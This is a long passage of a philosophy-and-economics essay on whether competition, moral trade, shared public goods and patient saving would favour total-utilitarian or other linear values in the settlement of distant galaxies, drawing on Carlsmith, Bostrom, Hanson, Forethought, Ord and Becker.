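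From then on, the advantage has to come from speed. On a journey of ten billion light-years at close to the speed of light, a probe that is 0.1 per cent slower than its rival arrives ten million years later. If both groups want the same galaxies, the slower group might lose all of them. If they stick to an agreement to split the sky in half, the slower group gets 99.9 per cent as far before the expansion of the universe stops it, and claims 99.7 per cent as much volume. Shulman estimated the handicap at a trillionth, which would delay the probe by days instead of millions of years.

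With a deadline, the outcome the pessimist predicts is therefore no longer inevitable, though the utilitarian is still not guaranteed an equal share. The result depends on how large the handicap is and what each side holds when the competition begins.

### Losses that an agreement could prevent

In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two problems that people often conflate when discussing competition. The first is waste that leaves every competitor worse off. Two groups might burn half the galaxies they reach because each is afraid of arriving second, or build huge arsenals because each fears the other's. Both would prefer to go slower and arm less, so both have a reason to agree to do so, though the agreement may be hard to make and enforce.

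The other problem is that the content of someone's values can put them at a disadvantage, which is a failure of the strategy-stealing assumption. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Both it and a utilitarian have a use for galaxies, so neither wants to burn them needlessly, and they can agree not to. An agent with growth-only values will not agree, because it does not regard the burning as a loss.

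Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that our descendants' "personalities" will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Given Carlsmith's distinction, the form this coordination can take depends on what the rivals want. Rivals who share an interest in avoiding waste can bargain, but if one agent wants the waste, the others can only coordinate to contain it.

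### Which disadvantages a total utilitarian has

Carlsmith lists several ways in which good values might be less competitive than other values. A strict total utilitarian, who cares only about the sum of wellbeing, would have only some of these disadvantages.

His main example is an agent that burns a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Travelling 2.5 million light-years at 99 per cent of light speed instead of 98 per cent saves about 26,000 years. A total utilitarian would also burn the galaxy if she expected the time saved to win her more than one other galaxy of equal quality. That might often be the case early in a race, so her disadvantage against such an agent is small until few unclaimed galaxies are left. The disadvantage also has a physical limit, because a probe already travelling at more than 99 per cent of light speed cannot go another 1 per cent faster.

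Moral constraints are a competitive disadvantage for people who think it wrong to lie, steal or kill even when doing so would make the world better. A strict total utilitarian has no such constraints. She might still keep her promises because others will not trade with someone who breaks them, but any rival could have the same reason. Many people who accept an aggregative view of what is good also accept limits on how to pursue it, and they would face the full disadvantage.

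Some strategies might win because they cause suffering. The most productive workforce could be a miserable one, or the most powerful state could be a tyranny. Carlsmith warns against concluding from the success of liberal societies over the past century that cruelty never gives a competitive advantage, because a century is a small sample of possible political arrangements. Unlike a growth-only agent, a total utilitarian would count the suffering as a loss, but she would still accept it for a large enough gain. Suppose that she could use 1 per cent of all resources during the race in a way that is as bad as her later use of the same amount would be good. If this raised her final share from 50 to 52 per cent, she would do it. Counting suffering as a loss therefore puts her at only a limited disadvantage, and many people would find her willingness to cause it more alarming.

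Having particular beings to protect is also a weakness. Someone who wants today's humans to survive has to keep fragile bodies alive on a planet whose position any enemy can predict. A strict total utilitarian would not have this problem, since she would accept replacing them with a larger number of equally happy digital minds. This makes her more competitive but a less attractive ally for most humans.

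A total utilitarian must supply all the resources needed to prevent value drift. If her successors stop caring about happiness, everything she has gathered is wasted by her standards. Preventing copying errors takes few resources, but Bostrom thinks that new abilities, learning and growth could change an agent's values in ways that are hard to predict. He suggests a "safety pact", in which an agent that is about to modify itself leaves a copy in charge, with authority to undo the change if it turns out badly. A growth-only agent needs less protection against drift, because any of its successors that lose interest in growth will tend to fall behind the others.

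Finally, careful agents take time to reflect, while reckless ones start at once, even if they are making mistakes by their own standards. A total utilitarian who is sure of her moral view can skip some of that reflection. She still has to learn which physical systems are conscious and what makes them happy, but she can leave those questions until after the race. Someone unsure about utilitarianism might want to think before sending out probes that nobody can recall.

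Without rivals, the delay would do little harm. If the affectable universe is a sphere about 15 billion light-years in radius, waiting 1,000 years puts roughly 0.00002 per cent of it out of reach, or about 4,000 of its 20 billion galaxies. The delay could mean losing everything if there are rivals, unless it also brings better engines. Across a distance of a billion light-years, a probe that is a millionth faster makes up for leaving 1,000 years later.

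Carlsmith also mentions that some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others. He admits his method is slightly unfair, because he can pick whichever rival would beat good values in each case. A real rival might have moral constraints or vulnerable people of its own. Growth-only agents are the hardest case because they have neither, but they are also a very particular kind of agent.

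### Whether defence is easier than attack

If owners can defend a galaxy with few resources, growth-only agents can take only what nobody else has claimed. Otherwise, everyone has to keep up with whoever builds weapons most aggressively, and a growth-only agent would not want to negotiate an end to the arms race.

Distance helps defenders. An attacker in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, could fire enormous lasers at the Milky Way that would arrive without warning and destroy planets or anything else on a predictable path. But the attacker would see its targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and its beams would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. By then, a habitat that had changed its speed by one kilometre per second could be anywhere within about 17 light-years of its expected position. Missiles can steer toward a moving target, but one that travels at 90 per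 cent of light speed arrives about 280,000 years after the light from its launch, and the defenders need only nudge it off course. Invaders who want to settle also have to slow down, which takes a lot of fuel and makes them easy to see.

A growth-only agent has no reason to start a war that would consume more resources than it wins, since the war would slow its growth. But to stay safe, defenders still have to scatter and keep moving, so they cannot rely on large fixed structures around stars, which may be the most efficient way to use a star's energy. For a total utilitarian, any lost efficiency is a direct loss of value, because the same energy supports fewer happy minds.

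Attackers do better at close range, where they can see their targets. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz 2025) argues that present-day conflict in space favours whichever side seizes the initiative, and that the best defence there is an immediate counterattack. If this remains true within the solar system, growth-only agents would be most dangerous before anyone leaves it, and a group that lost everything at that stage could never go on to defend a galaxy.

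In a comment on Carlsmith's talk, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that defence is about 80 per cent likely to have the advantage in most respects, so leaving growth-only agents unrestricted would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. He reasoned that whoever reaches resources first can protect them with a small fraction of those resources, unless an attacker uses far more. But he wanted serious precautions in cases where the advantage of defence is still uncertain.

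The estimate implies that almost everything is lost if attack has the advantage and almost nothing if defence does, and the second part looks optimistic. If defence took a tenth of all resources even in the favourable case, the expected loss would rise to 28 per cent. Even defence that takes few resources protects only territory that someone already holds, and Hanson's race is for unclaimed territory. Greenblatt's figure therefore depends on careful settlers reaching a large share of the galaxies first, or at about the same time as their rivals.

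Greenblatt treated vacuum decay as a separate danger. This is a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. He thought it perhaps 40 per cent likely that an advanced agent could trigger it. Most growth-only agents would have little reason to try, because it would not normally bring anyone more resources. But a single agent with unusual aims might be enough to cause it.

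### Whether anyone would make growth-only agents

Bostrom and Carlsmith each suggest how agents that pursue only expansion could arise, even though few people want a universe that contains nothing else. Bostrom thinks some people alive today would come close to being such agents, because if they could copy their minds, they would make many copies and gladly give up leisure to make more. Carlsmith describes a more gradual route, in which nobody needs to decide to create a pure growth-only agent. An agent that starts to value money or power for its own sake may gain a slight edge over one that keeps asking what they are for, and selection can build on each small step.

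A growth-only lineage that appeared late, however, would need a long time to catch up. If it started with a billionth of all resources and grew 0.1 per cent a year faster than everyone else, it would take about 21,000 years to match the rest combined. If growth stopped after 2,500 years, its share would have risen only about twelvefold, to around a hundred-millionth of the total. Growth-only agents are a serious threat if they appear early, have a much larger advantage, or take resources by force.

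It is also unclear how bad a victory by agents that value only growth would be. Carlsmith points out that they would have to be very intelligent and inventive to build spaceships and outwit each other. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, their universe would be full of conscious beings. He compares it to nature, which some people admire and others see mainly as suffering. For a total utilitarian, the victory would be a partial loss if the average life in that universe was worth living, and worse than an empty universe if it was not.

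### Restricting growth-only agents

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require substantial restrictions on competition, at least against growth-only agents. A civilisation might forbid anyone to create them, or limit settlement, reproduction and military power so that such agents cannot get far ahead.

Bostrom prefers to change which traits succeed. He thinks preventing every dangerous variant would require banning experiment and self-improvement, which would produce a fossilised society. A government could instead tax the activities that crowd out eudaemonic life and subsidise the agents that lead it. But a single country that did this would grow more slowly than its neighbours and eventually lose to them. Bostrom therefore argues that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could succeed. It could be a democratic world government, a stable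 alliance, or even a shared moral code that includes its own enforcement. To keep order across space, it could give every settler a basic desire to obey its laws and pass that desire on. It could also delay settlement until it knew how to do this reliably.

Bostrom acknowledges the obvious danger that such a power becomes oppressive and permanent. Carlsmith adds that it could be incompetent or cause stagnation, and that people who favour more control tend to imagine their own ideal version of it. He also doubts that anyone could foresee and suppress every selection process, including those inside the governing body.

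Hanson agrees that halting evolution is the only way to stop our descendants from coming to value reproduction above all, but he rejects this remedy. It would require a strong government over the whole civilisation, and would last only until that civilisation met aliens who had kept evolving. The civilisation might also slowly rot while it defended old values in a changing universe. Carlsmith is less worried about aliens, because he suspects life is so rare that we may never meet any.

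Greenblatt's estimate allows a rough comparison between the dangers of competition and those of a ban. If unrestricted competition would lose 20 per cent of the future's value, and a working ban would save all of it, the ban is worth having only if its chance of ending in a permanent and worthless tyranny is below 20 per cent. A ban that covered only growth-only agents should be less risky than general control over reproduction and technology. It would also have wide support, because it would benefit everyone who wants resources for some other purpose, even a paperclip maximiser. But it would be hard to enforce, because an agent that wants growth for its own sake behaves almost exactly like a total utilitarian who is still saving.

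## The view that abundance and trade favour linear values

In Shulman's and Hanson's accounts, settlers gain or lose resources by growing faster or slower than their rivals. Linear values could also gain resources without faster growth. A person who becomes rich enough may run out of things to buy for herself and turn to an aim that can always absorb more money. People who are content with a small part of the universe may also sell the rest of their share to someone who wants it.

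### What one person does with more money

Most people care about several things, and their wealth affects how they divide their spending among them. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) illustrates this with a person who gets √x units of value from spending x dollars on her own food, shelter and luxuries. She gets 0.025 units from every dollar she spends on another good, however much of it she already has.

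The slope of √x is 1/(2√x), so after $100 of private spending, one more dollar on herself adds 0.05 units, twice the 0.025 it would add if spent on the linear good. After $400 the slope has fallen to 0.025, and she spends every further dollar on the linear good. That good therefore gets 60 per cent of her money if she has $1,000 and 99.96 per cent if she has $1 million.

A weaker concern for the linear good delays the switch but does not prevent it. If each dollar spent on the good is worth k units, private spending stops at 1/(4k²) dollars. Someone who cares a thousand times less than the woman in the example would spend $400 million on herself first. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought expects that after advanced AI has transformed the economy, the people who decide how society goes will be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. Most of them would then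 have more than $400 million.

The evidence that private wants are easily met therefore supports the view that abundance favours linear values, because people who soon have enough for themselves spend the rest of their money on other things. That money goes towards linear values only if they have at least a slight linear concern to begin with, which need not be a moral one. Forethought's examples include wanting 2,000 identical blissful copies of oneself twice as much as 1,000, collecting galaxies for their own sake, and building ever more shrines to oneself.

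### What rich people do now

Forethought regards current giving by the rich as weak evidence that much greater wealth would not greatly raise the share of spending that goes to altruistic ends. Billionaires already have far more than they could easily consume. Forethought puts their total wealth at around $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 per cent. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or some 6 per cent of that income. Within rich countries, wealthier people may even give a smaller proportion than others do.

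On the √x model, someone with $10 billion who gives nothing away must value a dollar of any linear good at less than 0.000005 units. That is possible, but billionaires do not spend all of the other 94 per cent of their income on themselves. Much of it stays invested, and we cannot tell from the figures whether its owners are saving for some grand purpose.

Giving is also very uneven. Fortune reported in June 2026 that one philanthropist, MacKenzie Scott, gave a third of the previous year's $19.2 billion in American "megagifts". The low average may therefore reflect a few people who behave as the model predicts and many who don't. If so, abundance would lead a minority to spend their wealth on linear aims and would change everyone else's spending little.

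The model may also be wrong about how people decide. Forethought observes that people rarely give a much larger share of their income after learning that charities do far more good per dollar than they had thought. They behave as if they had a fixed budget for doing good. Someone who always gives 5 per cent of her income would not give a larger share if she became vastly richer.

A bargain inside one person could produce this behaviour. Suppose one part of her cares only about private spending and another only about a moral good. They divide her money by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their two values. If each part's value is the square root of what it gets, they split the money in half at any level of wealth. But if the private part has the logarithmic value ln(1 + x) and the moral part is linear, the moral part gets 66 per cent of 10 units, 92 per cent of a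 million and 96 per cent of a trillion. Linear values gain here too, but the private share stays constant if neither part is closer to being satisfied than the other.

### Selling what is far away

Trade between people could have a larger and faster effect. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul, who make such a trade. Victoria is a vegetarian for the sake of animals, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Giving up meat is a small sacrifice to him for several hundred dollars a year in aid, and she roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering.

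The same kind of bargain works for galaxies if some people want only what is near. Forethought imagines a society in which most people would be almost fully satisfied by a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to the utilitarians, who would give up only one 20-billionth of the affectable universe. The majority would still get almost everything they wanted. The utilitarians gain proportionally more the less they own at the start. If they own half of the galaxies, trade can at most double what they have, but if they own 1 per cent, it can multiply it almost a hundredfold.

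*Convergence and Compromise* mentions other differences that would make trade worthwhile. Some groups may want resources soon, while others are willing to wait. Some may accept a galaxy that aliens might already have settled, while others prefer a guaranteed one nearby.

The online essay *Stratified Utopia* develops the division in detail. It distinguishes "mundane" values, such as raising children or partying at the weekend, from "exotic" ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. In the future it describes, Earth and its surroundings are used for mundane values, and successive shells of space further out are used for increasingly exotic ones. The innermost shell is much like our world without extreme poverty or factory farming, while one of the outermost might contain vast numbers of small minds in constant euphoria.

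In the essay's example, the mundane side gets 100 units of value from owning everything near and 1 from owning everything far. For the exotic side, the numbers are the other way round.

| Division | Mundane side | Exotic side |
|---|---|---|
| Each side gets half of everything | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Each side gets what it values most | 100 | 100 |
| Each side gets what it values least | 1 | 1 |

Both sides nearly double their value by swapping. In this example both have linear values, and the gain comes entirely from their preferences for different locations. If the mundane side is also satiable, it loses even less by giving up distant galaxies. It may also care more about security than about money, so total utilitarians might offer to help defend the solar system in exchange for galaxies.

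Lack of trust could be an obstacle to trade. Ord distinguishes factual trust, that the other side will do what it promised, from counterfactual trust, that it would not have done so anyway. Receipts, inspections and deposits can support factual trust. Counterfactual trust is harder to establish, because even someone who agrees to become a vegetarian as part of a trade cannot be sure that he would never have become one on his own. Someone with satiable values may have had no plans for distant galaxies, and a utilitarian will be reluctant to pay her to stay away from them. She would have more to sell if others recognised her as their owner.

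The author of *Stratified Utopia* puts the chance of something like this division at about 5 per cent. The estimate multiplies four probabilities:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Resources go to whoever values them most | 75% |
| Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence | 50% |
| They still want different resources when the division takes place | 45% |
| The division lasts | 30% |

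The author calls this multiplication naive and says that further thought could easily change the result. The estimate also covers only one outcome, and linear values could do well in others. For example, if exotic values had much more influence than mundane ones, the second premise would fail, but linear values might get everything.

The third premise could fail if people gave their AI systems open-ended instructions, such as to make as much money as possible. Such a system would compete for distant stars even though its owner had no use for them. The author argues that rivalry for status is less of a threat, because people show off with expensive things rather than large ones, and land near Earth would be scarce and expensive. The author also expects markets, negotiation and even war to produce a similar division, since each side would fight hardest for what it values most. One reader replied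 that a war would more likely end with one side taking everything.

### What a galaxy might cost

A rough estimate from early 2026 prices an average galaxy at the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market now. The upper figure is based on the assumption that all 20 billion galaxies together are worth as much as all the world's present assets, about $500 trillion. Counting only the $260 trillion that people can readily invest gives $13,000. The lower figure is based on the assumption that if the galaxies together sold for less than 1 per cent of world assets, whoever held power 1,000 years later would call the sale unfair and undo it.

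The price of a distant galaxy would depend largely on how much wealth belongs to people who want distant galaxies. If they held all the world's wealth and wanted nothing else, they could pay up to $25,000 per galaxy. If they held 1 per cent and nobody else was interested, they could pay only $250 per galaxy, but they would still get all of them. A low price would therefore mean that a small group with linear values had gained a very large share of resources.

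These figures also assume that ordinary owners can keep their share of world wealth until the sale. A person with the average wealth of about $60,000 could then afford two or three galaxies at the top price. *If the stars were given out today* similarly calculates what people would get if the stars were divided in proportion to present wealth, counting 100 billion stars in each galaxy. With $500 trillion of assets, that is 4 million stars for every dollar. But the fund managers, revolutionaries or owners of newer technology might take much of today's wealth first, leaving very few people with even one galaxy.

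The supply of galaxies is also uncertain. *Stratified Utopia* cites a model by Hanson in which expanding aliens leave humanity with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At 30 million, $500 trillion comes to about $17 million per galaxy. But the outermost galaxies may be cheap even without aliens, because a probe that reaches them can never return or exchange messages with home.

### Whether the sales would be fair and final

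The trade looks less fair if the sellers do not understand what they are selling. One critic compared it to buying up a village's rivers before a drought that the villagers know nothing about. The comparison is apt if a seller misunderstands a fact, such as that her descendants will need energy from elsewhere when their own stars burn out, but not if she understands this and still wants only a limited future for them. A species whose only wish is to preserve a sacred teacup would lose nothing by giving up the stars, provided the buyers kept the teacup safe, and would gain nothing from half a universe full of other teacups.

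Real sellers, however, might change their values. Someone who sees no use for a second galaxy today might adopt a linear view after more thought, and find that she has sold nearly everything she now wants. Forethought expects that reflection aided by very capable AI could make linear views more common.

The date of the bargain also matters. In the √x example, a person who can spend only $100 on herself would give up almost $2 of the linear good for one more private dollar. Once she has more than $400, she would give up less than $1. So early buyers would get galaxies cheaply from people who are still poor. Waiting until everyone is rich, or letting sellers buy back some of what they sold, would make the trade fairer but reduce the buyers' gains.

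Some people may object to the division even if every seller is well informed. *Stratified Utopia* describes it as troubling that one set of values might get 99 per cent of the stars, but expresses doubt that counting stars, gold or land is the right way to measure fairness. Other conflicts are over the near resources. Two religions may want the same holy site, and someone who regards wild nature as a place of terrible suffering will not be content to leave Earth to people who want to preserve it.

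A later government could also reverse the sales, either by refusing to honour old contracts or by shooting down the buyers' probes. A government that acted 1,000 years after the sale could still reach nearly all the same galaxies, and with slightly faster probes it could get to the distant ones first. Buyers would be safer once they had settled a galaxy, if defence is easier than attack. Before then, their best protection may be to pay enough that few people want the sale undone, or to ensure that many groups own galaxies and would lose from a general seizure.

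### When both sides are linear

Trade is much less useful to a total utilitarian if everyone else has linear values too. A paperclip maximiser will demand a lot in exchange for a distant galaxy, because it wants the galaxy as much as the utilitarian does.

Two such owners can still look for a use of resources that suits them both. Suppose one cares only about pleasure, the other only about freedom, and each owns a galaxy. If each uses its own galaxy only for what it values, each gets one galaxy's worth of value. If both build societies that achieve 60 per cent of the greatest possible pleasure and 60 per cent of the greatest possible freedom, each gets 1.2 across both galaxies. Even a perfect compromise would give each only 2. A hundredfold gain would require at least a hundred owners and a use of resources that was ideal by all their standards.

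Forethought doubts that such compromises will be common between linear views, because each view may have a very specific best use of resources. Similar views can be especially hard to combine. Two people who value worship above everything but worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

### Paying for a shared good

People with linear values might gain far more if they also shared a weaker concern alongside their separate ones. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a hypothetical case in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill her galaxy with copies of herself, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values a galaxy of the shared good a thousandth as much as a galaxy of her own copies.

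Acting alone, each person makes copies and gets a value of 1. If they all agree to produce the shared good instead, each gets a million galaxies of it, worth 0.001 per galaxy, for a total value of 1,000. Everyone is a thousand times better off by their own standards, although nobody cares much about the shared good. The agreement is worthwhile for any group of more than 1,000 people.

The shared good is a moral public good, something many people want to exist for moral reasons but few want enough to pay for alone. The term is Christiano's, but Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that the sight of poverty distressed him and that he benefited equally no matter who paid to relieve it. He argued that people might all be willing to contribute if everyone else did.

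A second example adds ordinary private wants. Ten billion people share $100 trillion, and each values outcomes by the formula

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is what she spends on her own basic needs and comforts, y what she spends on copies of herself, and g what everyone together spends on the shared good. Forethought compares three situations.

| Who decides | Private wants | Copies | Shared good |
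|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler with all the money | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The ruler stops private spending at $400, as before, and puts the rest into copies, since a dollar of copies is worth 5 billion times as much to her as a dollar of the shared good. People acting separately each do the same with their $10,000. If they act together, each dollar a person gives up puts $10 billion into the shared good, which is worth 0.05 to that person. That is twice the value of a dollar of copies, so nobody makes copies. Each person also stops private spending at $100, where the slope of √x is 0.05. Each person's total value rises from 260 to 505.

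The switch from copies to the shared good is abrupt. An agreement among 4 billion people would make each dollar spent on the shared good worth only 0.02, less than a dollar spent on copies, so they would spend nothing on the shared good. With 6 billion people, each dollar would be worth 0.03, and they would stop making copies. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that people will value their private linear goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will be a few billion. It therefore favours spreading power widely, provided people can still act together.

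How selfish people are may then matter less than which values they share. Total utilitarians could get most of what they want from a population that cares about happiness only slightly, as long as nearly everyone does. But people may prefer to cooperate in smaller groups. Suppose a nationalist values a unit of copies of herself at 1, a unit of benefit to her nation at 0.01 and a unit of the universal good at 0.0001. An agreement with a billion compatriots makes each unit she gives up worth 10 million to her, while an agreement with all 10 billion people makes it worth only 1 million, so she will choose the national project.

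The most widely shared good is not always one that a total utilitarian would choose. People might agree to punish wrongdoers harshly, to leave most of space as a nature reserve, or to create human-like minds even when other kinds would be happier.

### Free riders and taxes

In the example with a million galaxy owners, an owner who breaks the agreement and makes copies of herself gets a value of 1 from the copies and 999.999 from the shared good that everyone else provides. Her total is slightly more than the 1,000 she would get by taking part. Every owner has the same temptation, and if they all give in, each is back to a value of 1.

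An assurance contract is meant to solve this problem by binding the signatories only if enough people sign. One stubborn or mistaken person can block a contract that requires everyone's signature, but if only 90 per cent must sign, people may hope that it will succeed without them. Forethought modelled the 90 per cent version among 1,000 people who value the shared good 1 per cent as much as their own. In the equilibrium it calculated, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5 per cent, and the contract takes effect about a third of the time.

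A contract for a shared good can be very unlikely to succeed even when the possible gains are enormous. With 100 million people who value the shared good 0.001 per cent as much as their own, a successful contract would give each signatory $900 of benefit for $1, but the calculated chance of success is 0.001 per cent. If they valued the shared good a hundred times more, the chance would be 99 per cent. These figures apply to a single vote in which nobody knows what the others will do. Forethought has looked less closely at arrangements with several rounds.

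Better technology may not help, because people who can alter their own minds might stop caring about the shared good before anyone asked them to contribute, hoping that others would still provide it. An organiser could respond by offering the contract to everyone who had ever cared, but those who had changed their values would refuse, and the contract might fail.

Taxation avoids this problem by making everyone pay. In the example with 10 billion people, a tax of $9,900 each would raise the value to each person from 260 to 505, so everyone would vote for it even though no one would give the money alone. Forethought considers this the most promising method and therefore favours keeping at least one government, or a few, with the power to tax.

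However, the same tax would cut value from 260 to 10 for someone who did not care about the shared good. Total utilitarians could be in that position if the majority chose a good that utilitarians considered worthless. A majority could also ban things that only a minority values, preventing trades that would otherwise have satisfied both groups.

Forethought also discusses a more speculative solution, evidential cooperation in large worlds. It rests on the assumption that the universe, or a wider multiverse, contains vast numbers of agents who reason in similar ways but cannot affect one another. Whether one of them contributes to a shared good or free-rides, her choice is evidence that the others will do the same. Even a sole ruler would then have a reason to choose the shared good. The researchers disagree about how strong this reason is, because agents who think alike may also want the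 same private things. The argument also fails for anyone who thinks a choice should be judged only by what it causes.

### Preferences that change the result

Cooperation does not always increase spending on shared goods, and spreading power can reduce it. The next table shows the share of 100,000 units of resources that would go to a shared good under three kinds of preference, when one ruler holds all the units or 10,000 people hold equal amounts. As before, x is each person's private spending and g is total spending on the shared good.

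| Preference | One ruler | 10,000 people, separately | 10,000 people, together |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x + 0.1√g | 1% | 0.0001% | 99% |
| Always give 5 per cent | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| The smaller of x and 1, plus 0.00005g | 99.999% | 90% | 90% |

In the first row, people who act separately do worst, because each has little to spend and still gets a lot from her own consumption, while the ruler has much more than she needs. Cooperation more than makes up for this disadvantage, because when one person changes her contribution, everyone else's changes with it.

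Cooperation changes nothing in the second row, because people with fixed budgets give the same amount even when their giving achieves more. In the third row, each person wants exactly one unit for private use. A single ruler keeps one unit and gives the remaining 99,999 to the shared good, whereas 10,000 people keep one unit each. Even when they cooperate, another unit for the shared good is worth only 0.5 to each of them, so they satisfy their private wants first. The case for spreading power widely is therefore weaker if private wants have a sharp limit and people care very little about what they share.

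### Threats

Bargaining can also transfer resources away from total utilitarians. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice commits to mistreating a great many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, the world is worse by his standards than if he had never met her.

Total utilitarians are vulnerable to this kind of extortion because more suffering always matters to them, however much already exists. Doubling the scale of a threat doubles what they stand to lose. An agent that values only growth doesn't have this weakness, because a rival can threaten only its resources. Cooperation could make the problem worse, because a large group with a shared aim is a tempting target for anyone who can threaten that aim.

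Even threats that use few resources could do great damage if suffering is easy to produce. Suppose that 1 per cent of all resources went into carrying out threats, and that each unit produced 100 times as much suffering as a unit used elsewhere produced happiness. The suffering would cancel out all the happiness produced by the other 99 per cent. Even if nobody carried out a threat, total utilitarians might have given up most of their resources to prevent it, and their scruples might stop them from making threats of their own.

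Moral trade creates a milder form of the same incentive. Ord points out that someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start doing so in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord is not very worried, because people would stop making such offers if they believed the offers did more harm than good. This argument is less reassuring about threats, because a firm policy of refusing to pay discourages only those who know about it and believe it, and someone who has already committed to a threat may carry it out anyway.

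Forethought thinks it is worth trying hard to prevent threats, even if this requires large sacrifices, but is not sure that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them. Agents who care nothing about suffering would lose a source of income under such a system and gain little protection. Total utilitarians might have to pay them to agree.

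## Patience, saving and risk in economic selection

Trade can move resources towards linear values even if everyone saves and invests alike. In practice, people save different amounts and take different risks, and economists have worked out in some detail how these differences affect who ends up with the wealth. Their results raise doubt about whether linear values gain an advantage, because markets may reward patience and a moderate appetite for risk rather than the wish for ever more resources. Total utilitarians may or may not have those traits.

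### Why the most patient end up with the capital

In 1928 the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey conjectured that the most patient families in an economy would come to own all the capital if some families cared more about the future than others. Becker (1980) proved this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*.

The families differ in pure time preference, which is how much less they care about something merely because it happens later. Suppose patient families discount the future by 1 per cent a year and impatient ones by 3 per cent. While capital earns 4 per cent, both groups save. But with a fixed number of workers, each new machine adds less to output than the last, so the return falls as capital accumulates. Once it drops below 3 per cent, the impatient families start to spend their capital. The patient ones keep saving until the return reaches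 1 per cent, and by then the impatient families have only their wages.

The result assumes that families pass on their level of patience unchanged forever and cannot borrow against future wages. If they could borrow, the impatient would pledge those wages to the patient as well. It also assumes that every family takes the rate of return as given, which is hard to believe once a few families own everything, because they could keep the return up by saving less.

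Population growth can also change the outcome. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) studies an economy where new people keep arriving without any wealth. Such an economy may settle in a state where less patient people also own capital, and a government can bring this about with public debt, a wage tax or a capital subsidy.

Small differences in patience take centuries to have their full effect. If people value consumption logarithmically, they spend a fraction of their wealth each year equal to their rate of time preference. Suppose 1 per cent of all wealth belongs to people with a rate of 0.1 per cent, everyone else has a rate of 2 per cent, and all earn the same return. The patient group's share rises to 6 per cent after a century, 54 per cent after 250 years and 99 per cent after 500.

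### Patient utilitarians and patient others

Total utilitarians reject pure time preference because they count happiness the same whenever it occurs. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". A utilitarian may still discount the future a little because humanity might die out, a danger that is the same for everyone. A selfish investor also discounts for her own death, but a utilitarian has much less reason to if her successors will share her aim.

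The economist Philip Trammell has applied this reasoning to charity. Market returns partly compensate savers for their impatience, so a donor who is not impatient earns that compensation without minding the wait. At a real return of 5 per cent, $1,000 becomes about $131,000 in a century. If there is also a 2 per cent chance each year that someone seizes the fund or its managers abandon its purpose, the expected sum falls to about $17,000. Waiting is then better unless a dollar given today does more than 17 times as much good as a dollar given in a hundred years. It might, because the benefits of educating a child or preventing a war can also compound.

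People with limited aims for the distant future can be just as patient, however, and linear values do not guarantee patience. Somebody who values happy lives linearly but discounts the future by 5 per cent a year will spend everything now if her investments earn 3 per cent, because a dollar invested for a year is worth only 98 cents to her today. If selection favours patience, as Christiano claims, it therefore favours total utilitarians only because they reject pure time preference, and it favours patient people with limited aims just as much.

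### What linear value adds to saving

Between equally patient people, the shape of their values can still affect how much they save. In the standard model, an investor's spending and wealth both grow at the rate

(r − δ)/γ,

where r is the return on capital, δ is her pure time preference and γ measures how fast extra resources lose their value to her. If γ is 1, doubling her spending halves the value of one more unit. If γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. The logarithmic formula in the first section approaches a γ of 1 for someone rich, and the satiable formula approaches 2. Linear value has a γ of zero, and the formula no longer applies, because the investor simply saves everything while r is above δ.

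The table shows what three rich investors would do if each earned 5 per cent and had a pure time preference of 1 per cent.

| Value | Share of wealth spent each year | Growth of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Satiable | 3% | 2% |
| Logarithmic | 1% | 4% |
| Linear | None for now | 5% |

The investor with satiable values expects to be richer later, when extra resources will mean less to her, so she prefers to spend some of them now. An investor with linear values doesn't have this reason to spend early. If all three investors start with equal resources, after a century the linear investor has about 2.7 times as much as the logarithmic one and 20 times as much as the satiable one.

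Linear value is itself an advantage here, but only while the return on capital, r, exceeds the investors' rate of pure time preference, δ. In Becker's long run, the return has fallen to the time preference of the most patient investors, so r − δ is zero for them and they have no reason to keep accumulating, whatever the shape of their values. The model also assumes that the satiable investor spends according to a plan, but if she is content she might leave her surplus invested.

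### Organisations that plan for the distant future

Hanson thinks patience will eventually win among organisations and cultures as well as investors. In *Long Views Are Coming* he notes that all kinds of living and social units have competed to control the distant future, yet nearly all their behaviour is short-term. It took a lot of cultural selection to get farmers to save grain for winter and seed for spring. Organisations can now carry out modest plans over a few years, but mostly fail at longer ones. He argues that if competition continues for long enough, it should produce units that care about the distant future and can plan for it, and that these should come to dominate.

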